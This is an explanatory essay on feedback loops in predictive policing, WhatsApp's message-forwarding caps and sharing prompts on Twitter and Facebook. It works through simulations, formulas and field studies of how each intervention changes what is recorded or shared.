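The model has two areas, A and B, and one police officer. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer finds an incident, the urn gains another ball of the colour drawn.

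Let a and b be the numbers of records for the two areas. Let p be the chance that a visit to A finds an incident, and q the chance for B. The officer visits A with probability a/(a+b), so the expected additions per day are

A: p·a/(a+b)

B: q·b/(a+b).

Each day, the system adds records in the ratio p·a to q·b, where p and q are the true crime rates and a and b are the numbers of existing records. To learn the true rates, it would have to add records in the ratio p to q, but the existing records distort each day's additions.

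If the true rates are equal, new records arrive on average in the same ratio as the existing ones. With 80 records for A and 20 for B, that ratio is 4 to 1, so A's share stays at 80% on average. Chance still moves the shares early on, but each new record matters less as the total grows, and eventually the shares settle. Ensign and colleagues show that the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting numbers. If each area starts with one record, every final split is equally likely. If they start with 80 and 20, A's final share usually lies between 72% and 88%, so the officer could patrol forever without the records showing that the two areas have equal rates.

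If the crime rates differ at all, the area with the higher rate eventually gets all the police, whatever the starting records. Ensign and colleagues give the example of crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B. A fair allocation would send 52.4% of visits to B, but the model sends 100% there in the long run. The records grow like two bank accounts that pay 10% and 11% interest, where the second eventually holds nearly all the money.

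However, the loop can take a very long time to reach its long-run outcome. In this example, apart from chance fluctuations, B's records must grow about 2,000-fold before their ratio to A's doubles. The loop runs much faster if the system discards old records, as PredPol does by training on a limited period. If 1% of records drop out each day and the total stays steady, the ratio doubles in about two years.

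### Selective discarding and a uniform limit

To correct the loop, Ensign and colleagues draw a second ball whenever the officer finds an incident, and add the incident to the urn only if the two balls differ in colour. An incident in A therefore enters the records with probability b/(a+b), which is B's share, and an incident in B enters with probability a/(a+b). The expected additions become

A: p·a/(a+b) · b/(a+b) = p·ab/(a+b)²

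B: q·b/(a+b) · a/(a+b) = q·ab/(a+b)².

The factor ab/(a+b)² is the same for both areas, so new records are now added in the ratio p to q. As they accumulate, they outweigh the starting records, and each area's share of the records approaches its true share.

If A and B again have records of 80 and 20 and equal true rates, about 80 of the next 100 discoveries come from A and 20 from B. The filter keeps 20% of the discoveries from A and 80% of those from B, or 16 from each, and discards the other 68. The two records therefore grow by equal amounts instead of 4 to 1. The police can still investigate the discarded discoveries, because the filter removes them only from the data that the forecasts use.

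A uniform rate limit could mean recording only every tenth incident, wherever it happened. This divides both p and q by ten and leaves the ratio of p·a to q·b unchanged. Ensign and colleagues make the same point about a low crime rate, which in their model produces a "slowed" down version of the ordinary urn. The table compares average results after 1,000 discoveries, starting from 80 and 20 with equal true rates.

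| Rule | Discoveries recorded | Records for A and B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record everything | 1,000 | 880 and 220 | 80% |
| Record every tenth | 100 | 160 and 40 | 80% |
| Discard selectively | about 465 | about 312 and 252 | 55% |

The uniform limit discards the most data but doesn't correct the feedback loop. With rates of 10% and 11%, it would make the drift towards B ten times slower, but B would still end up with all the police. A delay helps only if something else weakens the loop in the meantime, and nothing in the urn does. Selective discarding changes the final allocation of police because it removes more of the data that the loop overproduced.

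The filter discards more data as the records become more imbalanced. It keeps a fraction 2ab/(a+b)² of the discoveries, which is half when the records are even and about 2% when they are 99 to 1, so learning is slowest where the records are most distorted. Ensign and colleagues point out an alternative from survey statistics, which keeps every incident but weights it by the inverse of the probability that police would visit the area. At 80 to 20, an incident in A would count as 1.25 and one in B as 5. However, a few chance discoveries in a rarely visited area can then change the forecast a lot.

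### Tests with Oakland data

Ensign and colleagues tested the filter with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They compared Top1, the area with the most recorded drug incidents, with Top2, the area with the second most, and with a randomly chosen area. The three areas had 609, 379 and 7 recorded incidents, while their estimated true rates were 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents per day. Top1 had 87 times as much recorded drug crime as the random area, but only 1.6 times as much estimated drug crime. A fair allocation would send 56.7% of police to Top1 when it is paired with Top2, and 61.0% when it is paired with the random area.

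In 1,000 runs of an urn that lost 1% of its balls per day, the unfiltered system moved towards sending all police to Top1 in both comparisons. With the filter, the shares approached the correct values.

The team then replaced the urn with PredPol's algorithm, which is adapted from earthquake forecasting. Each recorded incident temporarily raises the forecast for its area, as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. The algorithm trained on the previous 180 days of records, and the simulation sent police to one of two areas with a probability proportional to its forecast. Over 300 simulated years, PredPol's allocations fluctuated wildly from run to run and did not settle at the correct shares. The filter, which now used the forecasts instead of the numbers of records, brought the allocations close to the correct shares, although they remained noisy. It changed only the data going into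 PredPol's program, so a police force could in principle use it without seeing how the software works.

### Incidents that residents report

Real records also include incidents that residents report, which do not depend on where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues first assume that these reports match the true crime rates, p in area A and q in area B. If reports and discoveries have equal weight and A's share of the records is x, additions to A are proportional to p·(1+x) and additions to B to q·(2−x). The shares settle when the additions have the same ratio as the records. Top1 then gets 59.9% of police instead of the correct 56.7% when paired with Top2, and 65.9% instead of 61.0% when paired with the random area.

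Crime reports therefore also change where the system settles, because they bring in information from outside the loop. They do not remove the error, as Ensign and colleagues emphasise, but in these examples they reduce it from around 40 percentage points to between three and five. The researchers suspect this is partly because they assumed the reports were accurate. In their simulations with PredPol, the system still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

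The filter should apply only to discoveries. Filtered discoveries and accurate reports both arrive in the ratio p to q, so their sum does too. Ensign and colleagues also give extra weight to reports from the area police did not visit, which this argument does not require.

Crime reports are often a poor measure of actual crime. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey in which between 13% and 33% of victims, depending on the district, had gone to the police. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on reported crimes alone, with no feedback from patrols. The model predicted only 20.4% of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén, where victims reported least, but 126.1% in Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported. Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting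 rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the predicted hot spots were often in the wrong places within the district, because reporting also varied from one square kilometre to the next.

The filter cannot correct this kind of error. It adds incidents to each area's record in proportion to what officers find per visit, which matches true crime only if officers find and record the same fraction of it everywhere. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but officers search more people in A and record three incidents per visit there for every two in B. The filtered records will settle at 60 percent for A and 40 percent for B. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if discoveries and reports do not track true crime.

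The method also requires police to visit every area at random with a known probability. If a force patrols only the areas with the highest forecasts, it makes no discoveries in the others, and no filter can supply the missing data. Ensign and colleagues expect their solution to work for more than two areas, but they note that much smaller probabilities might cause technical difficulties.

### Do real patrols produce the loop?

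PredPol's makers objected that their system used neither arrests nor drug offences. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data included crime reports as well as arrests, and that even representative records become unrepresentative once police find additional crime in the places the forecasts select. Her reply supports the reasoning behind the feedback loop but does not show how strong the loop is in practice.

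Patrols may also deter crime, which would add a correcting loop in which more police lead to fewer incidents and lower forecasts. Akpinar and colleagues review field trials with mixed results. One in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that crime fell. In Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and by 24% in chronic ones, and 20,000 patrols led to only four arrests. If patrols produce so few arrests, arrests can hardly drive a runaway feedback loop, although officers may record other incidents that do.

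Ordinary hot spot policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes, has a similar loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared it with PredPol's algorithm over 300 simulated days in Baltimore. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of eight settings and had the smallest average racial gap in police allocation in five. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol amplified bias faster overall and might do worse over a longer period, although that racial gap grew fastest under ordinary hot spot policing in five settings. In some settings the loop shifted police towards White neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland. Extra officers also have diminishing returns in their model, where one officer has a 50% chance of detecting a crime and two have a 75% chance. In the urn model, twice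 as many visits find twice as many incidents, which makes its loop stronger.

Removing bias from the records does not make the forecasts useful. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) found that predictions from software sold to police in Plainfield, New Jersey, were right less than 1% of the time. Kent Police, the first British force to try predictive policing, cancelled its PredPol contract because it was hard to show that the program reduced crime, as Wilding and Burgess report in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*.

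Police forces have nevertheless continued to use such systems. In February 2025 Amnesty International UK reported that at least 32 British forces had used geographic crime prediction or risk tools, and called for a ban. In January 2026 the British government announced plans to invest £115 million in AI for the 43 forces of England and Wales, according to Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall*. Wilding and Burgess write that the College of Policing, which sets standards for those forces, is examining about 100 AI tools already in use, including some for predictive policing. In the United States, R Street Institute's July 2026 *What Works in American Policing Part 6* still describes forecasting where crime will occur as promising, but calls for safeguards and for checks that the tools work.

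*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) checks the records themselves by comparing each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas and flagging outliers. This could show a police force where its data need scrutiny, but it does not estimate how much crime is missing from the records, so it cannot supply the true crime rates that Ensign and colleagues assume.

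## WhatsApp's limits on forwarding messages

WhatsApp is a messaging app with billions of users. Its end-to-end encryption lets only the sender's and recipients' devices read a message, so the company cannot check a rumour before it spreads. Instead, it uses amplification caps, which limit forwarding regardless of a message's content. The caps target a feedback loop in which people forward a message from one chat to others, where more people can do the same.

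### From 256 chats to one

In 2018, mobs in India killed more than two dozen people after false rumours about child kidnappers circulated on WhatsApp (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025, *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*). Until that July, a user could forward a message to up to 256 people, according to MIT Technology Review. On 19 July, WhatsApp announced a test of lower limits in *More changes to forwarding* (2018). The new maximum was 20 chats at once worldwide and five in India, Fortune (2018) reported, and Indian users also lost the quick forward button next to photos and videos. In January 2019, after six months of testing, the company set the limit at five chats for everyone.

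In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, WhatsApp set a stricter limit on messages labelled "forwarded many times", allowing users to forward them to only one chat at a time. Two years later, it began to restrict messages that had been forwarded at least once. Users could forward these to only one group at a time, according to *WhatsApp is enabling new forwarding limits*, a report by WABetaInfo, a site that follows the app's test versions.

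The user guide Guiding Tech describes the three rules. A new message can go to up to five chats at once, including groups. A message that has already been forwarded can also go to five chats, but only one can be a group. A message labelled "forwarded many times" can go to only one chat. In 2025, Liu and colleagues still describe a general limit of five chats, with only one group for messages that have already been forwarded.

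WhatsApp has since started to limit bulk senders as well. Pavithran's *New WhatsApp limits could block messages to people who don’t reply* describes a monthly limit on messages to people who have not answered. By October 2026, some users could not start new chats until the next month, according to *¿Podría usted quedarse sin enviar mensajes en WhatsApp?* in the Colombian newspaper El Pilón. This limit applies to unsolicited messages, unlike the forwarding caps, which also restrict friends and relatives.

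### Breadth, depth and the hidden counter

The breadth of a cascade is the number of chats each person forwards a message to, and its depth is the number of relays in the longest chain. If each person forwards to c chats, and on average f people in each of those chats forward the message in turn, the loop gain is

g = c·f.

A breadth cap limits c but not f, which depends on how tempting the message is and how many people are in the chat. f cannot exceed 1 in a chat with one other person, but it easily can in a group. The median group in Liu and colleagues' Indian data had 104 members, so f is about 1 if only 1% of members forward the message.

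To apply the stricter rules, the app has to know how many times a message has been forwarded. WABetaInfo explains that each message carries a hidden counter, which goes up when someone forwards the message but does not record who wrote or sent it. The user's phone decrypts the message anyway, so it can read the counter, add one and encrypt the new copy without revealing anything to the company's servers.

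*WhatsApp Explorer* (2024), a paper on a tool for donating WhatsApp data to researchers, defines the counter as the number of times in a row a message has been forwarded, with the label appearing at five. If one person forwards a photo to 1,000 chats, a few at a time, every copy has a count of 1. The counter therefore cannot identify a message that became popular without a long chain of forwards.

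WhatsApp's rules use this depth counter to tighten a breadth cap, but they never stop a chain, however long it gets. The table shows the effect if one member of each group forwards the message (f = 1) to as many groups as the rules allow and no group receives it twice.

| Rule | Groups reached in 5th relay | Groups reached in 10th relay | Total after ten relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five groups every time (2019) | 3,125 | 9,765,625 | 12,207,030 |
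| Five groups, then one after five relays (2020) | 3,125 | 3,125 | 19,530 |
| Five groups, then one after the first relay (2022) | 5 | 5 | 50 |

The 2022 one-group rule lowers the gain to 1 in this example, so growth becomes linear. If two members of each group forwarded the message, the gain would be 2 and the cascade would keep doubling despite the rule. A cap of one chat guarantees an end to exponential growth only if the chat contains one other person.

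The strictest rule applies to few messages. Liu and colleagues found that about 24% of the messages in their data had arrived as forwards, but only 1.5% had a forwarding count of five or more. *WhatsApp Explorer* reports a similar figure, roughly 1%, for both India and Brazil.

### What the company's figures leave open

WhatsApp said in April 2020 that its earlier limits had reduced forwarding by 25% worldwide. Later that month, it said the one-chat rule had cut the spread of highly forwarded messages by 70%, according to The Verge's *WhatsApp says its forwarding limits have cut the spread of viral messages*.

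Neither figure has a control group of similar users who kept the old limits over the same period. This matters most for the 70%, because the company introduced the rule after what it called a significant increase in forwarding at the start of the pandemic, and some of that increase might have faded without the rule.

Forwards can fall even when just as many people pass a message on. If everyone who used to forward a message to five chats now sends it to one, forwards fall by 80%. Each person is sharing the message less widely, but this does not show that users became more cautious. And if some users save a video and send it as a new file, the number of highly forwarded messages falls while the video continues to spread.

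The figures also don't separate rumours from other messages. The Verge pointed out that nobody could know whether the messages that disappeared contained misinformation. The caps could have reduced jokes, prayers and false cures equally, or mostly one of them.

### Simulations and data from WhatsApp groups

Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated the breadth cap on networks of real public groups, which anyone with an invitation link can join. They collected data around elections from 5,839 political groups in India, 414 in Brazil and 217 in Indonesia, and linked groups that shared a member. Each simulated message started with one random user. Everyone in a group that received the message was exposed to it and had a fixed chance of forwarding it, to at most 5, 20 or 256 groups.

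Limiting forwards to five delayed the spread by up to two orders of magnitude compared with a limit of 256, but it did not stop highly shareable messages from reaching the whole network. That outcome was almost inevitable in the basic model, because its users never lose interest and keep getting new chances to forward. Melo and colleagues therefore also tested messages with a limited lifetime. With a limit of five and sharing probabilities of 10%, a message that circulated for 100 rounds still exposed more than half of the users, and one that lasted 150 rounds usually reached nearly everyone.

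Whether the delay helps depends on how soon people lose interest in a message. About 80% of the images that the team tracked across groups lasted no more than two days. With waiting times based on real data, it took over two weeks for more than 80% of users in the Indonesian network to share a message, so most images would vanish long before that. In India, one version of the simulation exposed 60% of users within 200 minutes. The Indian data contained more automated, spam-like posting, which shortened the waiting times, so ordinary users there may be slower than the simulation suggests.

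Content can spread quickly despite the five-chat limit. Poynter (2019) reported that after Brazil's education minister claimed that universities were full of debauchery and "naked people", circulation of old images of nude students rose by 950% within 24 hours. The increase might have been larger without the cap, but fact-checkers still had little time.

Melo and colleagues suggest a quarantine early in an outbreak, in which WhatsApp would temporarily stop suspect users or content from spreading further. This would make use of the delay, but someone would have to decide what is suspect, which isn't necessary with a cap that applies regardless of content.

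Large cascades seem to grow mainly through longer chains under the breadth caps. *Virality of Information Diffusion on WhatsApp* (2024) analysed 760,000 messages from 1,600 Indian groups and found that depth increased markedly with cascade size, while breadth changed less, except for images. Most research on public platforms such as Twitter has found that breadth is the main factor in cascade size. The paper attributes the difference to WhatsApp's strict breadth limits, which is plausible, but it has no data from before the limits to test this explanation.

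Liu and colleagues compared kinds of content in a larger sample of more than 5 million messages from 5,953 groups. A professional fact-checker labelled content that people had forwarded many times. The researchers then treated each cascade as a tree and estimated its branching and depth. On average, misinformation spread from each group to 3.68 others and travelled 4.86 layers, compared with 3.47 groups and 4.77 layers for harmless viral messages. These small differences compound, so a tree with the misinformation averages contains roughly 770 groups, while one with the averages for harmless messages contains roughly 530.

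These sizes are rough because the researchers assumed that they had sampled about 2% of the groups a message reached and inferred the rest. In tests on artificial cascades, the method overestimated the depth of short ones by 17% to 25%. If the pattern is real, the same cap on depth would cut off somewhat more misinformation than harmless material, although the two overlap heavily.

### Ways round the limits

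The caps limit how many chats a user can forward a message to at once, not in total. As MIT Technology Review noted, a user can still forward a message to many people one by one. Reaching 20 chats took one action under the limit of 20, but it takes four under the limit of five and 20 under the one-chat rule. For a determined user, the cap is therefore only friction, like the prompts that Twitter and Facebook have placed before sharing. It works to the extent that people are unwilling to keep forwarding the message.

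A second way around the limit is the broadcast list, which sends one message to as many as 256 contacts. Guiding Tech recommends it to readers who reach the limit. Users can also save a photo or video and send it as a new file, or copy and paste a text. The app treats the result as an original message and restarts the forwarding count at zero.

Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Break the Chain*, looked for such gaps in about 10 million messages from 1,101 public groups for political discussion in Brazil. They concluded that users could easily share media beyond the limits. They also found that 59% of the duplicates of content WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times" lacked that label.

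Some of the copies in the 59% may have had a low count because they came through short chains, so the figure doesn't measure deliberate evasion. Anyone who receives one of these copies can still forward it under the looser rules, even if the same video has already spread widely. A counter that covered all copies would close this gap, but WhatsApp would have to recognise matching content across private chats.

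The label itself probably adds little protection. Cox (2023) reports that researchers at Loughborough University interviewed 102 British users of messaging apps and found that people often misunderstood what the forwarding labels were for.

### How a cap can raise the share of true messages

A forwarding limit that applies regardless of content may still improve accuracy if messages become less reliable as people pass them on. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2022) make this argument in *Learning through the grapevine and the impact of the breadth and depth*, using a model of the children's game of telephone. In one of their real examples, a tweet about a "street style shooting" in London's Oxford Circus invited people to join the crowd in a commercial. Within minutes, people were warning each other about a shooting in progress.

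In the model, the truth is either 1 or 0, and each relay can turn one into the other. For example, let 1 mean that there are no kidnappers in town and 0 that there are. Suppose the truth is 1. People turn a calm message into an alarming one with probability u = 0.15 per relay, and an alarming message into a calm one with probability v = 0.05. If a share q(t) of surviving messages is true after t relays, then

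q(t+1) = (1−u)·q(t) + v·(1−q(t)) = v + M·q(t), where M = 1 − u − v = 0.8.

Starting from q(0) = 1, this gives q(t) = 0.25 + 0.75·0.8ᵗ. The share falls towards 25%, and each relay removes a fifth of the remaining distance. Dividing true messages by false ones gives the formula of Jackson and colleagues for messages from a source T relays away:

true/false = (v + u·Mᵀ) / (u − u·Mᵀ).

For T = 1 this is (0.05 + 0.12)/(0.15 − 0.12), or about 5.7. The source's own report counts as the first relay because the source can also make mistakes.

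| Relays | Share of messages that are true | True messages per false message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 5.7 |
| 2 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 63% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 56% | 1.26 |
| 5 | just under 50% | 0.98 |
| Very many | 25% | 0.33 |

Messages become more likely false than true when 0.75·0.8ᵗ falls below 0.25, which happens at t = ln(1/3)/ln(0.8), or about 4.9 relays. A platform that stopped messages after four relays would therefore remove only those that are more likely to be false, and it could do so without knowing whether there are kidnappers. If there were kidnappers (a truth of 0), alarming messages would outnumber calm ones after any number of relays, by 19 to 1 after one relay and always by at least 3 to 1.

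The problem arises because the two error rates differ. If both were 0.1, true messages would outnumber false ones at any distance, though by a shrinking margin, and a cap would only discard useful evidence. Jackson and colleagues also assume that people follow the majority of the messages they receive. A perfectly rational reader who knew both error rates and the length of each chain could learn something even from distant messages.

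A depth cap is better than a breadth cap because it removes only distant messages, while a breadth cap also removes nearby ones, which are the most reliable. The next table uses the same error rates and assumes that each person hears from three others and passes on everything, and that messages travel up to six relays.

| Cap | Messages received | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
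| None | 1,092 | 517 | 575 | 47% |
| At most four relays | 120 | 71 | 49 | 59% |
| Each person hears from two others | 126 | 63 | 63 | 50% |
| Each person hears from one other | 6 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 62% |

The depth cap and the milder breadth cap leave about the same number of messages, but only the depth cap leaves a clear majority of true ones. The strict breadth cap produces a slightly higher share of true messages, but it does so by letting almost no messages reach the reader. Jackson and colleagues prove more generally that once a platform has capped depth at the critical distance, it has no reason to restrict breadth, because each remaining message is more likely to be true than false.

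The paper's illustration seems to favour the breadth cap. With slightly different error rates, the reader gets 58 true and 63 false messages without a cap, 22 and 18 with a depth cap, and 19 and 12 with a breadth cap. But the breadth cap result is better than the average, which at those error rates is about 16 true and 15 false messages if each person hears from exactly two others.

If chains can be endless and a platform can cap only breadth, the outcome depends on the loop gain. In the kidnapping example, true messages outnumber false ones only if the gain is below 0.875. If each sender forwards the message to five individuals, this requires that fewer than 17.5% of recipients pass it on. If each sender forwards it to five groups of 104 members, the threshold drops to about 0.17%, because WhatsApp's cap counts chats and not the people in them.

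The model fits WhatsApp imperfectly. The forward button makes an exact copy, so apart from lost context, a photo is as accurate after eight relays as after one. Errors enter mostly when people retell a story, crop a picture or write a new caption, and the altered version's forward counter starts at zero. A depth cap based on the counter would therefore miss many of the changes that justify it. It would mainly limit unaltered copies, including rumours that were false from the start, and the argument about accumulating errors doesn't apply to those.

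### Useful messages that the caps hold back

In the example above, the depth cap removes 526 false messages but also 446 true ones. A reader with many nearby sources can do without the true ones, but someone whose only news of a flood comes through six relays would hear nothing. Jackson and colleagues add that people close to each other may distort messages in the same direction, in which case looser caps could help by letting in messages from other groups.

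Most of the content that reaches WhatsApp's strictest limit is probably harmless. The fact-checker who worked with Liu and colleagues classified 1,149 viral items as normal, 401 as misinformation, 111 as hate speech and 116 as propaganda. The normal items included greetings, advertisements, local news and religious messages. A cap on all the viral items slows nearly two harmless items for each harmful one, although delaying a "good morning" picture does much less harm than delaying a health warning. WhatsApp acknowledged this drawback when it introduced the one-chat rule, noting that people also forward helpful information and had used the app to organise public support for health workers.

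In 2020, Facebook limited Messenger users to forwarding a message to five people or groups at a time, to slow misinformation during the pandemic and before elections (Sullivan, 2020, *Introducing a Forwarding Limit on Messenger*). It raised the limit in July 2025 because users wanted to reach more people at once, especially around holidays and special occasions, but kept the cap of five for certain accounts, such as those that had behaved suspiciously. The change is more convenient for most users, but it also lets ordinary users who forward a rumour in good faith send it to more people at once.

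## Extra steps before sharing on Twitter and Facebook

WhatsApp's caps block forwards that exceed the limit. Public social networks have also used milder friction, letting people share whatever they like but adding a step or a reminder first. The feedback loop is similar to WhatsApp's. Someone shares a post with their followers, some of whom share it with their own. The loop gain is the number of people who see each share multiplied by the chance that each of them shares the post again. The added steps and reminders are meant to lower that chance.

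A read-first prompt appears when someone is about to share an article they have not opened. A comment prompt opens a box for the user's own words when they share a post, which used to take one tap. An accuracy prompt reminds people to consider whether a post is true, sometimes by asking them a question. It can appear anywhere in the feed, so it may add no effort to sharing and has to work by changing what people pay attention to.

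### Twitter's two prompts in 2020

In June 2020 Twitter, now called X, began testing a prompt on Android phones for users who tried to retweet a link without opening it. The prompt began "Headlines don't tell the full story", as Search Engine Journal reported. Users could still retweet. In September the company announced that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that 33% more people opened articles before retweeting them, according to Neowin (2020). Some then decided not to retweet, but Twitter did not say how many, so the effect on sharing is unknown.

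On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter began prompting users worldwide to add a comment whenever they retweeted. The retweet button opened the screen for a quote tweet, which is a retweet with a comment. Twitter (2020) explained that anyone who left the comment blank would still send an ordinary retweet, so the prompt added at least about one tap.

In November, Twitter (2020) reported that retweets had fallen by 23% and quote tweets had risen by 26%, while the two together had fallen by 20%. If R and Q are the original numbers of retweets and quote tweets, then

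0.77·R + 1.26·Q = 0.80·(R + Q),

which makes Q about 6.5% of R. Out of every 100 shares before the change, roughly 94 were retweets and 6 were quote tweets. Afterwards there were about 72 and 8. Most of the lost retweets simply disappeared.

Individual users may have changed their behaviour by less than 20%, because each lost retweet also prevents later ones. At a loop gain of g, a cascade averages 1/(1−g) posts including the original, or g/(1−g) reshares. If g is 0.5, each original post gets one reshare on average. Reducing that average by 20%, to 0.8, requires a gain of about 0.44, which is an 11% fall in each person's tendency to share.

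Twitter concluded that the prompt had slowed misleading information by reducing sharing overall. It gave no separate figure for misleading posts and had no control group. Twitter had also stopped recommending tweets liked by people a user followed if the user did not follow the tweet's author, and it had restricted its list of trending topics in the US. Either change could also have reduced sharing.

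Twitter at first kept the prompt after the election, which MPR News' *Twitter keeps some measures it says slowed election misinformation* (2020) described as a significant change for a service that had long favoured fast sharing. It withdrew the prompt on 16 December because people were not adding the context it had hoped for. Of the additional quote tweets, 45% contained a single word and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. The prompt apparently reduced sharing, but there was little sign that it made people more thoughtful.

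### Unequal effects on news outlets

In *Sharing News Left and Right*, Ershov and Morales (2024) analyzed more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets and found that retweets fell by more than 15% on average just after the change. Outlets with poor ratings for factual accuracy did not lose more than the others, and may have lost less. The political difference was much larger, with retweets falling by around 20% for liberal outlets and only 5% for conservative ones. If both groups had started with equal numbers of retweets, the conservative share would have risen from 50% to 54%.

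Ershov and Morales considered other explanations, such as bots and the tone of the tweets, and concluded that conservative users were more likely to ignore the prompt. They found a similar pattern in college football, where teams from mostly Republican counties lost fewer retweets than teams from Democratic ones. This makes it less likely that election news alone caused the difference. Friction applied equally to every post can therefore still change the mix of posts, because some people respond to it more than others. Visits from Twitter to the outlets' own websites also fell, again more for liberal outlets.

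### Accuracy prompts in advertising slots

Accuracy prompts did well in surveys before anyone tested them at scale on a platform. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, combined 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants. The prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by 10%. But the participants knew they were in a study and only said what they would share.

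Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, measured what people actually shared. A team at Meta, Facebook's parent company, randomly assigned about 33 million American Facebook users to see either accuracy prompts or ordinary advertisements in certain slots. The treatment group saw an average of 3.2 prompts over three weeks in early 2023. Some prompts gave tips for critical thinking, some showed a nine-second video, and others included a poll on how important accuracy is. The team counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or Facebook's own classifier had flagged it.

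In the hour after the first prompt, 1.8% fewer users shared misinformation than in the control group. The effect was concentrated among the 6.5% of users who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial, whose probability of sharing it fell by 2.6%. These are relative reductions, so if 1,000 of these users would otherwise have shared misinformation in that hour, about 974 still did. Lin and colleagues found no significant effect over the full three weeks.

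An academic team tested more frequent prompts on Twitter in 2021 and 2022. Its three main experiments covered 75,763 users who had recently shared links to low-quality news sites, tweets about a "deep state" or hashtags from a Canadian protest against vaccine rules. The treatment groups were meant to see about three prompts a day for between 8 and 22 days. Their retweets of low-quality content fell by 3.7% relative to the control groups. Only about 60% of the treatment group saw any prompt, and the team estimates that the reduction among those users was 6.3%. A fourth experiment, with 81,290 less active users who had not recently shared such links, found no significant effect, and neither did an analysis that pooled all four.

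Lin and colleagues argue that small effects can add up because each person who doesn't share a post also avoids exposing their followers to it. The formula for reshares gives a rough upper estimate. If everyone became 2.6% less likely to pass on false posts, reshares would fall by 5% at a gain of 0.5 and by 21% at a gain of 0.9. But on Facebook the effect was detectable only in the first hour, so platforms would have to keep repeating the prompts.

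A later field study shows how hard such small effects are to measure. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, targeted 967,640 Twitter users with either a 30-second video about emotional manipulation or an unrelated one. They found no meaningful change in what people posted. Twitter's advertising system reached only about 30% of the listed users, and about a quarter of those watched, so at most 7.5% of the sample saw a video. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the video works. They also found that changing the period of analysis by a few hours could make effects appear, vanish or reverse, so they recommend choosing the period in advance. For the same reason, a result that holds for one hour but not for three weeks deserves some caution.

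### An extra click compared with a warning

In *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (2023), Guriev, Henry and colleagues compared several measures during the 2022 US midterm campaign. They showed 3,501 American Twitter users four political tweets, two true and two false, and asked whether they wanted to retweet one. One group had to make an extra click to confirm. Another saw a warning that a lot of false news circulates on social media and was asked to think carefully. A third received a link to a fact-check of the false tweets, and a fourth first had to judge the accuracy and political slant of all four tweets. The table applies the reported effects to the control group's sharing rates.

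| Measure | Shared a false tweet | Shared a true tweet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 30% |
| Extra click | 24% | no effect |
| Warning | 17% | 38% |
| Fact-check | 14% | 22% |
| Judging the tweets first | 14% | no effect |

The extra click and the warning reduced total sharing by about the same amount, three or four percentage points, but the warning led many more people to share true tweets instead of false ones. Participants could choose only one tweet, so part of the increase in true sharing may be substitution that would not occur in an ordinary feed, where people can share as many posts as they like.

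Guriev and colleagues explained the results with a model in which a measure can change what people believe about a tweet, make them care more about their reputation, or make sharing more laborious. Changes in belief explained almost none of the effect, even for the fact-check. The warning worked best because it made reputation matter more while adding little effort. This helps explain why an extra tap alone is a crude tool, since it adds as much effort to sharing a true post as to sharing a false one.

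### What people saw and what they believed

All these trials measured sharing. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) examined whether less sharing changes people's knowledge or opinions. During the 2020 election, they randomly assigned consenting American Facebook users to an ordinary feed or one with no reshared posts for three months. Removing all reshares is a much stronger intervention than a prompt, which prevents only some of them.

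The treated users saw substantially less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They clicked on partisan news less often, and their overall clicks and reactions fell. They also knew less about the news, although Guess and colleagues are unsure how far this would apply to all users. Political polarisation and other attitudes did not change significantly. Discussing this study and a related one, Guess said that platform features strongly shape what people encounter but that there was "limited evidence" of an effect on attitudes (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

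Reducing reshares therefore removed useful information as well as dubious material, and removing the dubious material did not measurably change people's politics within three months. However, the experiment changed only the participants' feeds, so their friends still saw reshares and could talk about them. If a whole platform reduced resharing for years, publishers might write different stories and friends might discuss different things, and the experiment could not detect such effects.

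### Friction with and without learning

*Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2023 preprint; final version 2025) uses a simulation to compare friction alone with friction that also teaches people something. Each of the 1,000 simulated users sees the 15 latest posts from the accounts they follow. An active user posts something new half the time and otherwise tries to reshare a post from the feed.

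The model gives each post a quality and an engagement value between 0 and 1, drawn independently from the density P(x) = 2(1−x), so low values are more common and the average is 1/3. Users normally choose posts in proportion to engagement. Friction stops an attempted reshare with probability f, because the user reconsiders or fails a short quiz. Once users have met friction, they choose by quality instead with probability ℓ each later time they choose a post.

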